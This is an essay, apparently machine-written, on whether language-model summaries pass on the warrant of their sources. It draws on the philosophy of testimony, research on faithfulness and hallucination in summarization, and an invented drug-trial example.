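# Whether Language Model Summaries Preserve the Warrant of Their Sources

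## Testimony, warrant and how a model makes a summary

A summary is a shorter version of a text, meant to keep what matters. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarize web pages, news reports, contracts, meetings and the activity logs of other software. The "AI Overviews" in Google Search, a few paragraphs of generated prose above the usual list of links, are probably the most widely read of these summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's own figure of more than 2 billion users and adds that many may not realize a machine wrote the answer.

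People who read a language model's summary usually want to learn about something beyond it, such as whether a drug works or what a contract requires, and they have not checked the facts themselves. Someone else had grounds for a claim and wrote it down, and a model then shortened that text. Philosophers have long argued about what a person may believe on another's word, and their vocabulary is useful here, although they developed it for human speakers.

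### Testimony, warrant and defeaters

In philosophy, testimony means saying or writing that something is so, in a way that may lead others to believe it on the speaker's word. Robin Hill, who discusses chatbots and testimony in Communications of the ACM, gives the everyday examples of people knowing their birthdays because their parents told them and finding a restaurant because a man on the corner gave directions. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018) quotes Hume's remark in *Testimony* and observes that most philosophers on both sides of the main dispute accept testimony as a source of knowledge. They disagree about how and when it provides that knowledge.

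Some definitions of testimony are narrower. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Nick Leonard describes one by C. A. J. Coady, which requires that the speaker have the competence or credentials to state the truth on the matter and that the audience need evidence about an open question. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In her "speaker" sense, a person testifies by reasonably intending to convey information. In her "hearer" sense, an act of communication is testimony if the audience reasonably takes it as conveying information, whatever its maker intended.

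Warrant is whatever makes a belief well founded and not a lucky guess. Suppose two people correctly believe that the last train leaves at 23:40, one from reading the timetable and the other on a hunch. Only the first has warrant. Some philosophers reserve the word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge and speak of "justification" when a belief is merely reasonable, while Leonard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, treats the two terms as interchangeable. The broad sense, which covers both, is the practical one for summaries.

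A defeater is information that removes or weakens a belief's warrant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of a bowl labelled "sugar". A person has good reason to think it holds sugar until the coffee tastes of salt, which shows that the belief is false. Other defeaters weaken the grounds for a belief without showing that it is false. In a stock case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, someone sees a widget that looks blue, then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its look is no longer a reason to think so. Learning that a summarizer often errs likewise weakens the reason to believe its summary, even though the summary may be accurate.

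Philosophers disagree about whether the light matters if the person doesn't know about it. Some say the fact alone keeps the belief from being knowledge, even if the person is being reasonable. Others say that only what is in the person's mind counts. Leonard also allows for doubts that a hearer ought to have, given the evidence, even if the hearer doesn't have them. A reader who has seen several reports of a summarizer's mistakes but still believes it may have a defeater without feeling any doubt.

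Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a hearer needs before believing a speaker. Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that a hearer must have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. They worry that without this rule, people would be entitled to believe a random blogger just because they had no reason not to. Non-reductionists, who look back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that trust is the default, and that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a defeater. They point to three-year-olds, who learn from parents whose record they could not have checked, and to travellers who ask strangers for directions. Critics respond with Lackey's case of someone who finds a notebook dropped by visiting aliens. It appears to be written in English, and one entry describes tigers eating some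 of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the entry, but doesn't seem justified in believing it. Elizabeth Fricker proposes a compromise that requires reasons from adults but not from small children, while Lackey's requires modest reasons from the hearer and actual reliability from the speaker.

The reader of a summary depends on both the source and whatever condensed it. A person can have excellent reasons to trust a medical journal and no information about the model that summarized it. For a reductionist, the reasons for trusting the journal do not carry over to the model. For a non-reductionist, the reader may trust both by default, if that default extends to models. Whether the reader should keep trusting the summary then depends on what they know, or should know, about how often summarizers make mistakes.

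### Three ways of making a summary

In the simplest case, a person supplies a document and asks for a shorter version. Software splits the request and the document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. The document affects the summary by shifting these probabilities, and no step in the loop checks whether a finished sentence appears in the document. Many newer models first generate working notes, in which they may review a draft, but the same loop produces those notes.

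Answering a question from the web takes more steps, which Google describes in a guide for website owners. The model first generates several related searches. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google's ranking systems then fetch pages from its index, and other software reviews the information on them. Finally, the model writes a response, which appears with links to pages that support it.

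Products add citations at different stages. Jeremy Hadfield and colleagues describe one arrangement in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead model makes a plan and starts several subsidiary models, typically three to five at once. Each runs its own searches and returns a condensed version of what it found. The lead model decides whether to search further, then writes a report from the condensed findings. Citations are added only after the report is written, when a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to find where they belong.

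A citation added after a sentence is written can still support it, even if the sentence did not come from the cited page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model produces a claim from what it learned in training and then cites a document that happens to agree.

A model can take in only so much text at once, and a week of meetings or the log of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) may well exceed that limit. One remedy is to summarize in layers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this to look for misuse of the feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A model reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images,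 to a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single request, from which the model writes a report on the user's overall activity. The model is instructed to cite representative interactions so that staff can open some of the originals. For a meeting, speech-recognition software must first make a transcript, and any transcription errors go into the first layer of summaries.

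### Copying and rewriting

Researchers divide summarizing methods into extractive ones, which pick out sentences from the source and print them unchanged, and abstractive ones, which generate new sentences. Chatbot summaries are nearly always abstractive. The difference is easy to put formally. If a document has *n* sentences, an extractive summary is some *m* of them, with *m* much smaller than *n*, so every sentence in it stands in the source. For abstractive systems, in the notation of *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024), training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize

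log *p*(*s*ⁱ | *D*; θ),

the log-probability of each successive piece *s*ⁱ of a summary given the document *D*. Both *D* and θ bear on the result. *D* is the source, and θ holds whatever training has left in the model, much of it from other texts. A word can therefore be probable because the document contains it, or because it tends to turn up in writing of that sort.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that this kind of training does not necessarily reward a model for staying with its source, and may even reward it for departing from it. They used BBC articles paired with introductory sentences written by journalists. These sentences often contained true information that was absent from the article, so a model trained on the pairs learns to add information too. For example, an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection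 as Conservative candidate for mayor of London did not give the year of the election. One model's summary included the correct year, 2016, but in the same sentence gave the candidate's name as "Zac Goldwin" and his party as Labour.

Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, in which a system garbles material from the document, from extrinsic ones, in which it adds material from outside. They accept additions that are correct and improve the summary, noting that a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game.

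Today's models get a good deal of further training, some of which encourages them both to stick to their inputs and to add to them. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the training for AI Mode, a more conversational form of search, rewards statements that are likely to be accurate and that the inputs support. It also encourages the model to add facts from sources such as the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things. Google concedes that AI Overviews and AI Mode may sometimes misinterpret a web page or miss context.

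Copying text from the source avoids much of this, since a sentence copied whole cannot pick up a wrong name, but it separates the sentence from its context. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 extracts that 16 systems had made from 100 news articles, and 30.3% had at least one problem. One article was about an Indian army team that planned to clear litter from Mount Everest. A system that copies fragments of sentences put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which wrongly implied that the climbers had died cleaning up litter, when they had died trying to reach the top.

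Errors as bad as that were uncommon. Only 1.1% of the extracts made a false connection between sentences or fragments, and 3.9% had a word such as "that" pointing to the wrong thing. Far more often, a word such as "he" or "but" appeared without the text it depended on, which confuses readers more than it misinforms them. A summary that only copies text from its source can therefore still mislead through what it selects. A chatbot asked for exact quotations still generates them token by token instead of copying them, so nothing guarantees that they match the source unless separate software compares the two.

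### One trial, four summaries

In an invented example, researchers at Harrow Bay Hospital try a drug on adults with a mild illness. The trial has 412 participants and is unblinded, meaning that patients and doctors know who is taking the drug. The median recovery time is 5 days with the drug and 6 without. In their report, the researchers write that the drug "may shorten recovery". They have reason to be careful, because the difference is only one day and people who know they are on a new drug may report recovery sooner. The drug has also been on sale since 2011 for another illness, but this is not in the report. Four models summarize the report.

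| Summary | Wording |
|---|---|
| Faithful | In an unblinded trial of 412 adults with mild illness, Harrow Bay researchers found that the drug may shorten recovery (a median of 5 days against 6). |
| Padded | The faithful summary, and then: "The drug has been on sale since 2011 for another illness." |
| Overstated | Harrow Bay researchers found that the drug speeds recovery. |
| Miscredited | In an unblinded trial of 412 adults with mild illness, the national medicines regulator found that the drug may shorten recovery (a median of 5 days against 6). |

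A claim in the summary is true if it matches the world, in this case what the drug does and what happened in the trial. It has support if the trial report backs it. Its strength is how confidently and how generally the summary states it, including its hedges and the population it covers. Its attribution is the source the summary credits.

The padded summary fails only on support, because the report does not back its extra sentence. That sentence is true, is no stronger than the facts allow, and is not attributed to anyone. If the model had written "the researchers note that", the attribution would also be wrong. Many readers would welcome the addition, but they could not tell it from a false one, even by checking the report.

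A summary can be false even when nothing else is wrong with it. If a clerk at the hospital miscopied some dates and both groups really took 6 days, the faithful summary contains a false figure. Comparing the summary with the report would not catch the mistake, because the report supports the figure and the summary is as cautious as the report and credits the right people.

The finding in the miscredited summary is as true, well supported and cautious as before. Only the name of the source is wrong, but a reader will mistake one hospital's trial for the work of a public authority.

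Strength is harder to isolate. The overstated summary omits "may" and the restriction to adults with mild illness, so its claim seems to cover everybody. The claim could still be true, and a larger trial might one day confirm it. Whether it is supported depends on how strict the checker is. A lenient checker would pass it because the report mentions shorter recovery, while a strict one would fail it because the report supports only the hedged claim. By the strict standard, every overstatement is also unsupported. Understatement is a better example for separating strength from support. "Harrow Bay researchers could not rule out that the drug helps some patients" follows from the report, is true and credits the right people, but it conveys much less than the researchers claimed.

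Warrant is a separate question because it belongs to the reader's belief, not to the wording. Suppose someone reads one of these summaries and believes it. Warrant may be transmitted, meaning that the researchers' grounds reach the reader through the model and the reader is about as well placed as someone who had read the report. It may be weakened, so that the reader has some reason to believe the claim but less than the report would have given, because the model may have changed something and the reader did not check. Or it may be laundered, so that the claim seems better founded than one unblinded trial can make it, only because it came through a trusted channel.

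## Whether knowledge can pass through a relay that lacks it

A relay is any person or system that passes on what a source said without having found it out. Summarizing models are relays, and there is a short argument that nobody can know things on their word alone:

1. A person knows something purely by testimony only if the speaker knows it.
2. The model does not know what its summary states.
3. So a reader does not know it purely by the model's testimony.

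The argument applies only to readers who neither compare the summary with the report nor reason from a record they have kept of the model's mistakes, since readers who do either have other grounds for belief. If it is sound, such a reader of the faithful summary of the Harrow Bay trial doesn't know that the drug may shorten recovery, even though the researchers do.

### Why a speaker might have to know

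Philosophers distinguish generating knowledge from transmitting it. Roughly, as *Testimony and the Transmission of Knowledge* draws the distinction, people generate knowledge when they perceive something or reason it out for themselves, and they receive it by transmission when someone who knows tells them. If testimony can only transmit knowledge, a speaker who lacks it cannot pass it on. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare this to paying a bar tab. A friend can pay for a drinker who has no money, but not if the friend has none either.

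Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) gives the best-known version of this view. According to Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, Burge holds that a hearer is entitled by default to rely on their own understanding of what the source said and on the source's rationality. Both entitlements hold unless the hearer has a defeater. If the source also has warrant, the testimony preserves it, and it combines with the hearer's own. The usual comparison is with memory. Someone who proved a theorem last year and remembers only the result still has the warrant that the proof gave. According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge holds that this kind of memory preserves warrant but never generates it.

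Burge's two entitlements can give a hearer some warrant even if the speaker has none or the hearer misheard. But to gain knowledge, the hearer must correctly grasp what the source asserted, and the source must know it. Robert Audi agrees about knowledge, writing that testimony "transmits knowledge but does not, as such, generate it", although he thinks it can generate justification. So even if the argument about models succeeds, neither Burge nor Audi has to call the reader's belief unreasonable. Whether Burge's second entitlement extends to a model depends partly on whether a model is a speaker.

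### The teacher who does not believe the lesson

Jennifer Lackey's main counterexample, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout creationist. Stella admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and holds her belief on faith. She also thinks that a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable library books, writes careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Stella doesn't know that humans evolved, because she doesn't believe it, but the children seem to have learned it from her. Lackey concludes that a speaker's words must be reliable, whatever the speaker's state of mind.

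In another of Lackey's cases, a neurosurgeon wrongly tells Millicent that her eyesight has become unreliable. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in a field and tells a friend about it. The warning defeats her warrant, so she doesn't know that there was a badger. Her friend never heard the warning and has good reason to trust her. In *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, Yu (2026) considers this the clearest challenge to the rule that speakers must know, because only Millicent has the defeater.

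Audi responds with a dilemma to the case of Stella, a teacher who would teach whatever her school required, true or not. If the children rely on her word alone, their beliefs are true only by luck and so aren't knowledge. If they also have reason to think that the school teaches only truths, they may know, but not purely by testimony. Peter Graham replies that this second possibility would rule out nearly everything people learn in classrooms as testimonial knowledge, though classroom learning is a standard example of it. The worry about luck is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any summarizer that would write the same sentence whatever the document contained.

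Audi, Elizabeth Fricker and Stephen Wright have also argued that hearers in such cases treat the speaker's words as a reliable sign, much as a farmer might predict rain from the behaviour of cattle. On this view, the children gain knowledge, but not testimonial knowledge. Graham and Lackey ask us to imagine two children with the same thoughts, one in Stella's class and the other taught by someone who believes in evolution. If the second child is relying on a teacher's word, the first seems to be doing so too.

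Fricker and Paul Faulkner object that trusting a speaker involves believing that the speaker knows. In Stella's case that belief is false, and they hold that knowledge cannot rest on a falsehood. An example by Ted Warfield suggests that it sometimes can. A man's watch shows 2:58 when the time is 2:57, and he infers that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. He surely knows this. A reader who wrongly believes that the model knows all about the trial could likewise know the result.

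Others defend the rule by defining "testimonial knowledge" as knowledge that comes from someone who knows. The argument about models then holds, but it is much less interesting, since readers could still know what they read in a summary even if that knowledge isn't called testimonial.

Sebastian Kletzl's defence bears most directly on summaries. He suggests that Stella's statements are short for "according to the biologists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", and she does know that the biologists say so. Carter and Nickel answer that science pupils hear a plain claim about the world and that Stella does nothing to qualify it. That seems right for a classroom, but a summary often says "researchers found that", and its readers usually know it is based on a document. They can learn from the summary what the researchers reported and then believe it on the researchers' authority. In that case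 the model would need to know only what the report says, not whether the findings are true.

### Knowledge at the first link

Faulkner accepts that the children learn from Stella, but he holds that the source of their knowledge is whoever established the facts of human evolution, rather than Stella, who passed it on. On this view testimonial knowledge needs a knower at the start of the chain, though not at every step. Lackey had already separated these two requirements in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999), and Carter and Nickel formalize the weaker requirement, for a knower at the start, as the first-link principle. In a chain of speakers *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, a hearer *B* knows that *p* on the word of *A*ₙ only if *A*₁ knows that *p* in some way other than by testimony. Malmgren points out that Burge qualifies his account to the same effect in a footnote, so Burge may never have quite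 held the stricter requirement of a knower at every step.

If the first-link principle replaces the strict rule, the argument no longer works against a summary of one document. The Harrow Bay researchers are the first link, and they ran the trial and know what they found. The model's lack of knowledge is therefore no more of an obstacle than Stella's disbelief.

The principle still excludes a good deal. Nobody at Harrow Bay knows that the drug speeds recovery in general, so the overstated summary has no first link for that claim. The padded summary's claim that the drug has been on sale since 2011 may have a first link, such as a regulator whose records were in the model's training data, but that link isn't the hospital. And if a clerk miscopied the dates, the researchers don't know the recovery times, so even a faithful summary can't pass on that knowledge.

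There are also counterexamples to the first-link principle. In one by Graham, a creationist teacher has a thorough grasp of the fossil record and teaches evolution because the school requires it. On a field trip, he finds a fossil and tells the class that the extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He doesn't believe it, and nobody else has seen the fossil, so the children would be the first to know. In a case from Carter and Nickel, three religious physicists expect to show that a certain particle does not exist. One of them observes it, and the other two repeat the experiment and approve the paper for *Nature*. Stella teaches the result to a high school class, though neither she nor the physicists believe it.

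Burge responded in 2013 that the chain may have the knowledge collectively, as with a long mathematical proof that no individual fully understands. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic. They note that scientific instruments can display readings in ordinary language, and that people learn from them without supposing that the instruments know anything. Joachim Horvath proposes a better version of the underlying intuition, that the first link must have access to a non-testimonial source of knowledge about what they say. This would cover the teacher with the fossil and the physicists, who had excellent evidence and lacked only the belief.

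Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, regard the dispute over such cases as unsettled and argue from probability instead. They assume that knowing something requires a certain minimum of confidence. A hearer who learns that a speaker has asserted a claim should, by Bayes' theorem, move to a confidence of

1 / (1 + *bx*),

where *b* is the probability that the hearer gave to the claim's being false divided by the probability of its being true, before hearing the speaker. The term *x* is how likely the speaker would be to assert the claim if it were false, divided by how likely if it were true.

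Suppose knowledge requires a confidence of at least 0.9, and a knowledgeable speaker has an *x* of 1/20. A hearer who thought the claim as likely as not (*b* = 1) ends up at about 0.95, which is above the minimum. A hearer who gave it one chance in five (*b* = 4) ends up at about 0.83, which is too low, even though the speaker knows and the hearer reasoned correctly. Now suppose a less reliable speaker has an *x* of 1/5 and is not confident enough to know. A hearer who already gave the claim four chances in five (*b* = 1/4) still reaches about 0.95. So what a reader can know from a summary depends partly on how likely they thought the claim was before reading it.

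### What a model would have to know

The argument's other premise is that the model does not know what its summary states. Knowledge usually requires belief, truth and warrant, and belief is the difficult one here. A model that knew the content of the Harrow Bay report should give the same answer to a question however it is worded, work out what follows from the figures and reject a misquotation. It would also have to do so because of what the report says, not because such reports usually say it.

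Some philosophers would accept something like this. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* (2025), Baggio discusses the view that a stable disposition to use a content in inference can replace belief, at least for understanding, and concedes that AI systems might then qualify. But he holds that genuine belief requires deliberate endorsement and commitment, which he distinguishes from patterns that training has left in a system. By that standard, a model could pass every test in the last paragraph without believing anything in the report.

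Baggio therefore grants that AI systems lack beliefs and uses Lackey's cases to reject the requirement that speakers know what they assert. He imagines a man named Tom who has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, which no doctor can explain. Tom's partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into a diagnostic system called HealthBot-X, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare disorder, and an antibody test to check for it. The doctors accept the suggestion and confirm the diagnosis. Baggio argues that this case has the same structure as Stella's, since a competent source gives others knowledge without having the relevant belief, so anyone who accepts that the children learn from Stella should accept that people can learn from the machine.

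The comparison is persuasive, but the example is less so, because the doctors have grounds of their own once the test comes back positive. Baggio replies that they would probably not have ordered the test without the system and that they had some understanding of Tom's condition before the result. But a lucky hunch could have led them to order the same test, and nobody would say that they knew the diagnosis from the hunch. Baggio also rejects the objection that such a system is a mere conduit for human sources. A summarizer given one document can fairly be called a conduit, but that is not an objection to it. He argues against the strict rule and sets the first-link principle aside in a footnote, so his conclusion is compatible with treating the author as the knower.

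Whether models have knowledge may not matter much, because a relay that has knowledge can also fail to pass it on. Fred Dretske described a wine drinker, George, who can always recognize a Médoc and knows that it is a Bordeaux. He can also recognize a Chianti, but he thinks Tuscany is in Bordeaux. After drinking a Médoc at a party, George tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux. He knows this, but he would have said the same after a Chianti, so Dretske thinks the friend doesn't learn it from him. Similarly, a model might know, in whatever sense models know things, that the Harrow Bay patients were adults. But if it also writes "adults" when a trial included children, then by Dretske's reasoning the reader doesn't learn the patients' ages from the summary.

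### When a relay preserves warrant

A relay without knowledge can preserve a source's warrant if the content survives, its survival is not an accident, and the reader has no defeater. Yu reaches a similar position after rejecting the strict rule, and requires a communicative route that connects the hearer to the truth by more than luck. A speaker's knowledge can secure such a route, and so can reliable institutions and stable practices.

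The content survives if the reader comes away with a claim that the source supports, stated no more strongly than in the source. The claim need not be identical to the source's, since every summary leaves something out. Even for ordinary conversation, *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation* argues that philosophers rely too heavily on a model in which the hearer recovers exactly what the speaker asserted. The content survives non-accidentally if the relay would have produced a different claim from a different document. Graham's requirement for testimony in general is similarly weak. As Carter and Nickel describe it, even wind in the trees that happened to sound like speech could inform someone, provided it would not make those sounds unless the apparent statement were true.

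A photocopier meets the first two conditions. It has no beliefs about the Harrow Bay trial, but it reproduces the hedges along with the figures, and a different page in the tray would have produced a different copy. Someone who reads a clear copy is about as well placed as someone who reads the original. If the reader learns that the machine sometimes swaps digits, they have a defeater for the recovery times, even if this copy is accurate.

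A human interpreter has to understand the language but doesn't need to know whether what the speaker says is true. An interpreter at a medical conference may have no opinion about the drug being discussed, and one in a courtroom may be sure that the witness is lying. Listeners can still learn from the speaker through either interpreter, because the interpreter's skill makes the translation depend on the original. But an interpreter who correctly guesses an unfamiliar technical term has preserved the content of that sentence by accident, even though the rest of the translation may be sound.

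Now suppose the Harrow Bay report is too long for a model and the software cuts off the results without warning. The model writes "a median of 5 days against 6" anyway, because figures like these are common in reports on mild illnesses. By chance they are correct. The summary matches the faithful one word for word, and a checker who compared it with the full report would mark every claim as supported. But the researchers' measurements had no influence on the figures, and the model would have written them even if the trial had found no difference. The reader has a true belief but hasn't received the researchers' warrant for it. An accurate summary therefore doesn't prove that warrant has passed through, because that also depends on how the model produced the summary.

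Real summarizers mostly fall between the photocopier and the lucky guess. A model may take most of its claims from the document and occasionally invent one, so its accurate sentences may be accurate only by accident. In an example from Alvin Goldman, someone picks a thermometer from a box in which all but one are stuck at 98°F. They happen to pick the one that works while their temperature is 98°F. Goldman thinks they don't learn their temperature, because they could easily have picked a broken one. A person who reads whichever summary comes up first may be in a similar position, even when that summary is faithful.

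Philosophers have not agreed on how often a relay may fail before its successes count as luck. Jäger and Shackel report that some think knowledge requires certainty, while others would accept a confidence threshold anywhere above one half. A model that nearly always copies numbers correctly but often drops hedges could preserve the warrant for "5 days" and lose it for "may shorten recovery" in the same summary.

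### Claims that no source made

The examples so far have used one document, whose author could serve as the first link, but many summaries draw on several. Suppose a model reads the Harrow Bay report along with two other invented documents. A survey of clinics finds that people with the illness go back to work on the day they recover, and a labour ministry estimates that each day of absence costs an employer £200. The model writes, "The drug could save employers about £200 per patient." This claim appears in none of the three sources, and perhaps nobody has thought it before. It has no first link, so whatever warrant it has must come from inference.

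Graham reports Burge's view that the warrant for a conclusion depends on the warrant for its premises. Each premise must therefore keep its warrant on the way from its source. The inference that joins the premises must also be good, and no source provides warrant for that inference. Here the inference would fail if most of the Harrow Bay patients were retired, even though every sentence in the three documents was true.

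Human researchers often combine other people's findings. *The Social Character of Testimonial Knowledge* discusses John Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors that took about 280 person-years of work. In Hardwig's simplified scheme, one physicist knows *m* and another knows *n*. A third learns *m* from the first and knows that if *m*, then *o*. A fourth learns *n* and *o* from the others and knows that if *n* and *o*, then *p*. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or the group knows *p* and no individual does. But in his scheme somebody knows each linking step. When a model combines the findings, it takes the fourth physicist's place, and nobody may have checked that *p* follows from *n* and *o*.

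A reader can fill the gap if the summary sets out its premises and where each came from. The saving of £200 is simple arithmetic, and anyone who sees the three findings together can work it out and look for weak points. That reader's reasoning generates a new warrant from premises that the summary transmitted. Readers may also know something that isn't in the sources. In a case from Graham, Susan, who works in a library, sees Judy knock over a statue. Her colleague Bill hears the crash from another section and phones to ask what happened, and Susan says it was Judy. She would have said the same if it had been Judy's twin, Trudy, whom she has never met and would mistake for Judy. But Bill can tell the twins apart and was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash, so he knows that it was Judy even though Susan doesn't.

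If the summary gives only the conclusion, the reader depends on the model's ability to reason. Baggio thinks AI systems can originate knowledge in this way and points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which produced results that biologists could not practically have worked out. A reliable enough system could give people good reason to believe its conclusions. But that reason would be the system's record on similar inferences, and the reputation of the hospital or the ministry would not substitute for it.

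A summary could accurately report that two sources agree on a claim and leave out that their evidence for it conflicts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on testimony, two detectives investigate a theft of curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph acted alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did. Both say that there was exactly one thief.

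The risk of error also grows as premises are combined. Suppose a reader is 95% confident in each of the three findings behind the £200 claim, and that errors in them are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 0.86. If knowledge requires a confidence of 0.9, the reader may know each finding and still not know what follows from them together. If the linking step also has a 5% chance of being wrong, the figure falls to about 0.81. A 2% chance that the summarizer misreported each finding lowers it to about 0.77. With fourteen such premises at 95% each, at least one is probably false.

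These figures change if the errors are related. The chance that all three findings are right could be as high as 0.95, if they are always right or wrong together, or as low as 0.85, if no two are wrong at once. The conclusion might also be true despite a false premise, since the drug could save employers £200 in some other way, but then the summary would be right by luck. Three independent sources that report the same finding can support it better than one. When each source supplies a different step in the argument, the chance that every step is right is no higher than the chance that the least likely step is right, though a summary could show the same three citations in either case.

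## Whether a model is a speaker, an instrument or a channel

Someone who reads a model's summary of the Harrow Bay trial could treat the model as a speaker and take its word. They could also treat it as an instrument and rely on its output as they would a thermometer reading, or treat it as a channel that passes on the researchers' word and trust the researchers. The reader's belief would have different grounds in each case, so different discoveries would undermine it.

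### Taking the model's word

People often treat chatbots as speakers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people accept a chatbot's factual claims much as they accept testimony, and stop doing so only when the chatbot describes its own inner states.

Most philosophers of testimony would not count a chatbot as a speaker. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this to the assumptions that a testifier must intend to testify, be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone a hearer can trust, not just rely on. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", although she accepts that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated still has a good basis for believing the announcement.

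Freiman keeps these requirements for people and proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the reader infer one. An AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. And receiving it must feel to the reader much like receiving testimony from a person. One of Freiman's examples is Helen, a virtual assistant that could give the number of COVID-19 vaccine doses administered worldwide to date, in a sentence nobody had thought of or decided to send.

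By Freiman's definition, a person obtains knowledge through AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the statement is true. This definition can't fully account for warrant, because it doesn't require reliability. The model that never saw the Harrow Bay results and guessed "5 days against 6" would satisfy every condition. Freiman may have meant only to identify a way people can acquire knowledge.

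In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) thinks the definition is also too narrow. He imagines a student who has several models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in one of the results. The professor sees that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Under the definition, the essay might not count as AI-testimony because a human chose it.

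Bell suggests keeping the ordinary concept of testimony and reasoning about models as if they were human testifiers, without granting them intentions. He adapts Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. On his version, it is reasonable to infer that relying on a model is right if the model has features similar to those that make it right to rely on human experts, and no known difference between the two stops those features from supporting reliance. People choosing between two experts look at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, and a reader choosing between two summarizers can do the same. The reader's warrant is then like a layperson's warrant for believing an expert, and evidence of bias or a poor record would defeat it.

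Bell concedes that the method works less well for questions that depend on how a model is built. A conscientious colleague who received the Harrow Bay report without its results would mention that they were missing. A reader who reasons about the model as if it were that colleague would expect the same warning, but the model may not give one.

### Answering for a claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines cannot testify. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act that makes the speaker responsible for defending the claim with reasons. Only a moral agent can bear responsibility, and most ethicists agree that machines are not moral agents. They conclude that machines cannot assert anything, and that machine outputs alone give nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

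Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. But the parrot hasn't committed itself to the claim that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green, and nobody can ask it to defend what it said. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks.

A person can make up for this by vouching for the machine. That person might be a designer or a regulator, and doesn't necessarily have to explain how the system works. It may be enough that they have seen it perform reliably over time and that their peers respect their judgement. If someone disputes the output, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who vouched for it but doesn't justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady add that a community could always discover that it was irresponsible to accept a system's outputs, so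 vouching can compensate for the gap but never remove it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that better models won't be enough unless institutions maintain the conditions in which people can demand reasons and take responsibility for their errors.

The claim that outputs give no reason for belief unless someone vouches for them seems too strong. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow that a person may watch a machine, conclude that its outputs track something and form beliefs accordingly. That person has a reason for belief, even if they are responsible for using it. Human testimony also sometimes comes from people who can't answer for it. Nobody would hold a four-year-old accountable for getting a caller's name wrong, but parents reasonably believe the child who says that Grandma phoned. It is more plausible to make the weaker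 claim that a reader has little reason to believe a summary if nobody answers for it and the reader knows nothing about the summarizer's record.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that today's models can assert, but for a different reason. When people pass on knowledge in the standard way, they cooperate, which requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation. Anyone who shows this respect is owed it in return. People don't owe it to language models, so Almotahari concludes that the models cannot have shown it. Freiman and Boaz Miller had asked why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, if travellers learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari replies that they learn it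 in different ways. A model may be more like a reliable clock, which people can learn from although it doesn't assert anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's sentences don't even have literal meanings, because the meaning of any expression depends on intentions and models have none. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and only the speaker's intention settles which. Yet they accept that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs, so their argument doesn't show that the reader of a summary learns nothing.

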